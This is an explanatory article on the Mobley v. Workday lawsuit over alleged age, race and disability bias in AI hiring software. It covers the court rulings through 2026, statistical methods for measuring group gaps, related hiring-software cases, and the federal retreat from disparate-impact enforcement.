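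Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). He needed substantial allegations that the members were in a similar position, and meeting this bar only allowed others to receive notice and join. Two months later, Judge Lin refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

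Chang describes the collective as covering about 1.1 billion applications. Workday gave that figure for all applications that employers rejected through its platform during the period. The figure does not account for the limits on who can join the collective, including the requirement that AI scored the application.

The members can sue together only if they have something important in common. Judge Lin accepted for now that they were all subject to a "unified policy", Workday's AI recommendation system. Workday objected that employers choose which features to turn on and that the effects could differ among them. Lin replied that statistics could prove the policy's net effect even if it had no effect at some employers.

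To do that, an expert would compare older and younger applicants for the same job and then combine the jobs. If the system recommends a share $y_j$ of younger applicants and $o_j$ of older applicants for job $j$, the average gap is

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(y_j-o_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where the weights $w_j$ are larger for jobs with more applicants. Comparing people within each job avoids Simpson's paradox. But the same average can come from very different patterns, as in this example with three employers of equal size.

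| | Gap at employer A | Gap at employer B | Gap at employer C | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar effect everywhere | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Effect at one employer | 30 points | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |

With 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants per employer, chance typically moves each gap by only about two points, so it can't explain the lower row. The cause is probably something about employer A, such as the skills it lists in its job posts. Under Judge Lin's preliminary reasoning, either pattern could support a group claim. Workday can now try to show that the system doesn't work in a unified way, and she will examine the evidence more strictly.

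The expert would also have to separate Workday's contribution from the employer's. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job post with those in an application and reports a result such as "strong" or "low". If older applicants use an older name for a skill, a gap could arise because the employer insisted on the new name or because the software did not treat the two names as equivalent. Rerunning the applications through the feature with only the wording changed would help to distinguish these causes.

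Another approach is to compare employers that use a feature with employers that don't. Suppose employers without it interview 20% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones, while employers with it interview 20% and 10%. The age gap is four percentage points without the feature and ten with it, so the feature may account for six of the ten points, provided the employers and their applicants are otherwise alike.

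Workday makes a rough version of this comparison in its latest filings, two documents from November 10 summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company asks the judge to break up the age collective and refuse to certify any wider class. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

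This is a good reason not to infer bias from rejections alone. But most applications fail at any employer, so the declarations couldn't show an effect like the one in the example, where 84% of older applicants get no interview without the feature and 90% get none with it. A shared platform also isn't necessarily a monoculture. By Workday's count, fewer than a fifth of these employers had turned on any of the disputed features, and the others could have judged applicants quite differently from one another.

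Workday also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. If so, an average across all three could hide a feature with no effect, and the plaintiffs may need separate evidence for each. For the overwhelming majority of those who joined the case, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. In 2025, Judge Lin had suggested that graduation year could substitute for age when looking for people to notify. An expert could also use it in a statistical test, but errors in the substitute would make a real gap between age groups look smaller. If the two groups were equally large and graduation year put 10% of each in the wrong one, a ten-point gap would appear as eight points.

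### The rulings of 2026

The law on age discrimination forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that applicants can't sue over disparate impact under this provision, a reading supported by the phrase "his employees". AARP, which represents older Americans, relies on "any individual" to argue that they can, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. A court in Judge Lin's district had agreed with AARP's view in a case against the accounting firm PwC, which settled in 2021 for nearly $12 million.

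Workday challenged that view in early 2026. It pointed out that Congress had considered amending the law to cover applicants explicitly but hadn't done so. It also argued that the PwC ruling was out of date because the court had deferred to the EEOC's interpretation, and the Supreme Court ended the general duty to defer to agencies in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judge Lin rejected both arguments on March 6. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that under *Loper Bright*, courts don't have to defer to an agency but may still find its reading correct. According to HR Dive, Judge Lin also thought the earlier precedent stood regardless.

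Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she also refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, so the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, may not consider it for years. If it eventually agreed with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, the federal age claim would fail regardless of the statistics, but the race, sex and disability claims would remain.

In March, Judge Lin had also dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, one of three plaintiffs who joined Mobley, because the complaint did not explain how software could detect her illnesses, which Bussing describes as cancer and asthma. The revised complaint alleges that algorithms can pick up indirect signs, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s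 Motion* that Judge Lin let that claim proceed on June 22.

The same ruling revived the claims under California's discrimination law. That law may protect applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. The law also makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that any particular employer broke the law.

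The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Issue | Position |
|---|---|
| Workday's liability as the employers' agent | Possible, if the allegations are true (2024) |
| Workday's liability as an employment agency | Dismissed, because Mobley didn't allege facts showing that it finds candidates for employers (2024) |
| Intentional discrimination by race or age | Dismissed, but could return if evidence of intent emerges (2024) |
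| Age claims by applicants | Allowed; not yet reviewed on appeal (March 2026) |
| Claims under California law | Allowed (June 2026) |
| One plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans | Dismissed, because she lacked permission to add it (June 2026) |
| Nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability | Requested in September 2026; hearing on March 9, 2027 |
| Breaking up the age collective | Requested in November 2026; same hearing |
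| Whether the software disadvantaged any group | Alleged and denied; no finding |

### Other complaints about hiring software

Employment Law Worldview reports that lawsuits over AI hiring tools have increased since 2022, and that some target the employer instead of the vendor. The lawsuits rest on several legal theories.

The most famous example of a biased hiring filter, an experimental résumé model at Amazon, never reached a court. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned it. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* explains that the model had learned from a decade of Amazon's mostly male hiring and marked down signs that an applicant was a woman, such as a women's college. Mobley mentions the Amazon model in his complaint against Workday, and Judge Lin accepted the example as some support for his claim. It shows that a neutral-looking model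 can learn such a bias, but not whether Workday's did.

*EEOC v. iTutorGroup* concerned a fixed age rule, though it is sometimes called the first AI hiring case. The EEOC alleged that an online tutoring company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Because such a rule explicitly treats applicants differently by age, the agency didn't need the statistics used to show that a neutral rule has unequal effects. An applicant had noticed the problem by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview, which was in effect a paired-application test. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that the EEOC never brought a case of its own against an employer's use of AI, which is consistent with viewing *iTutorGroup* as a case about a simple age limit.

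In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in 2025, a Black applicant alleges that the broadcaster's software rejected him for nearly all of the roughly 150 jobs he applied for by relying on stand-ins for race, such as schools and postcodes. He claims both unequal treatment and unequal effect. Because he sued a single employer, he doesn't have to show that hundreds of companies followed one policy.

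Also in 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint with civil-rights agencies against the software company Intuit and the interview platform HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who was seeking a promotion at Intuit. She alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a video interview, then rejected her and advised her to practise active listening. Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue says Intuit didn't use its AI scoring for that interview, though her captioning claim doesn't depend on whether it did.

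In a lawsuit filed against the vendor Eightfold in January 2026, two job seekers argue that its applicant scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that applicants should be able to see them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies breaking the law. The suit makes no claim about group differences. If the plaintiffs win, applicants of any race or age could get errors corrected when the software misreads their résumés.

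In Europe, two rulings on related technology could affect hiring filters. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Applied to hiring, that reasoning would make it harder for a vendor to argue that it only supplies a score and the employer decides. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for choosing who sees job advertisements discriminated by sex. The institute's rulings aren't binding, and the case concerned who sees a job advertisement, not how applicants are screened.

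### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley in court in 2024. In January 2025, after the change of administration, it removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website. That April, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

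The Office of Legal Counsel gave the fullest statement of the government's reasons in an opinion issued in June 2026 at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The office objects that employers can be liable for unequal results without any sign that they meant to discriminate. It argues that employers make decisions by race to avoid that risk, and that doing so is itself discrimination. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the three changes the office considers necessary, all of which would make it harder to challenge a filter.

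An employer would only have to show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. A vendor that scores applicants by their resemblance to current staff might meet that standard without evidence that the score predicts good work. Applicants would need stronger proof that the filter itself caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. They would also have to show that an equally effective alternative was available. In the earlier example, the version with 70% of hires staying for a year could still qualify as an alternative, but the one with 66% could not.

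The concern about race-based decisions is partly justified, because validating a filter is expensive and an employer might find it cheaper to adjust scores by race until the gap disappears. But Title VII doesn't require equal results from an employer that can justify its filter. Congress wrote the test for that justification into the statute in 1991, after a Supreme Court decision had made the employer's defence easier, so a standard as loose as "convenient" is hard to reconcile with the text.

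The opinion also has limited legal effect. It binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the law, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain. Lucas said the opinion would provide clarity, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). But Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called it a risk to employers.

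Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking their filters for unintended bias. An employer that finds a gap between groups and changes its filter could be accused of deciding by race, but if it stops checking, it could lose a private lawsuit over a gap it never noticed. Removing an input that doesn't predict job performance is safer than adjusting scores by group.

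Applicants can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency takes no action. But they then lose an investigator who can demand records before a lawsuit begins. Few people can afford to replace that investigator, and most don't know which software screened them.

States can fill part of the gap with their own discrimination laws. Since October 2026, Connecticut has gone further by barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Applicants there still have to prove discrimination.

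### What discovery could reveal

Discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, could reveal much more than the audits New York requires. With scores, ages and records of which features each employer had turned on, experts could calculate the gap between older and younger applicants within each job and check whether it appears only where a feature was on. They could also ask which versions of a model the vendor tested and why it rejected any with smaller gaps. If the records identified repeat applicants, experts could count how often the same people were screened out by several employers.

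So far the plaintiffs have obtained much less. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler that Workday can keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The company's public statements that it tests for bias didn't change that. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing without showing the results to the people suing it.

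Judge Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. The customers' contracts allow Workday to release the data under a court order, but she found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown this gave Workday a legal right to obtain it on demand. Some subpoenaed employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She encouraged the parties to reach an agreement.

Workday had to hand over workforce reports and documents about its duties as a federal contractor, because it uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. These records might show whether it knew of possible disparities. But they cover only one employer, so they can't establish that the tools had a common effect across hundreds of employers.

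A verdict against Workday would show that its software disadvantaged a group of applicants at the employers that used it. To get an order stopping the practice, the plaintiffs need to prove only that they couldn't compete on equal terms, not that they would have been hired. Damages for a lost job would require individual evidence, which is far harder to provide. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 older applicants got jobs, and 5,000 would have if the software hadn't penalized them. Statistics could show that older applicants lost 1,000 jobs, but not which of the 96,000 unsuccessful applicants would have got them.

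If the number of jobs was fixed, 1,000 younger people were hired instead. A victory for Workday could be even less informative. It might win because the records lack ages, because its features don't form a single policy, or because an appeals court decides that the age law doesn't cover applicants, and none of these would show that the software was fair. Neither side has to find out how many of the rejected applicants found jobs elsewhere and how many are still looking.
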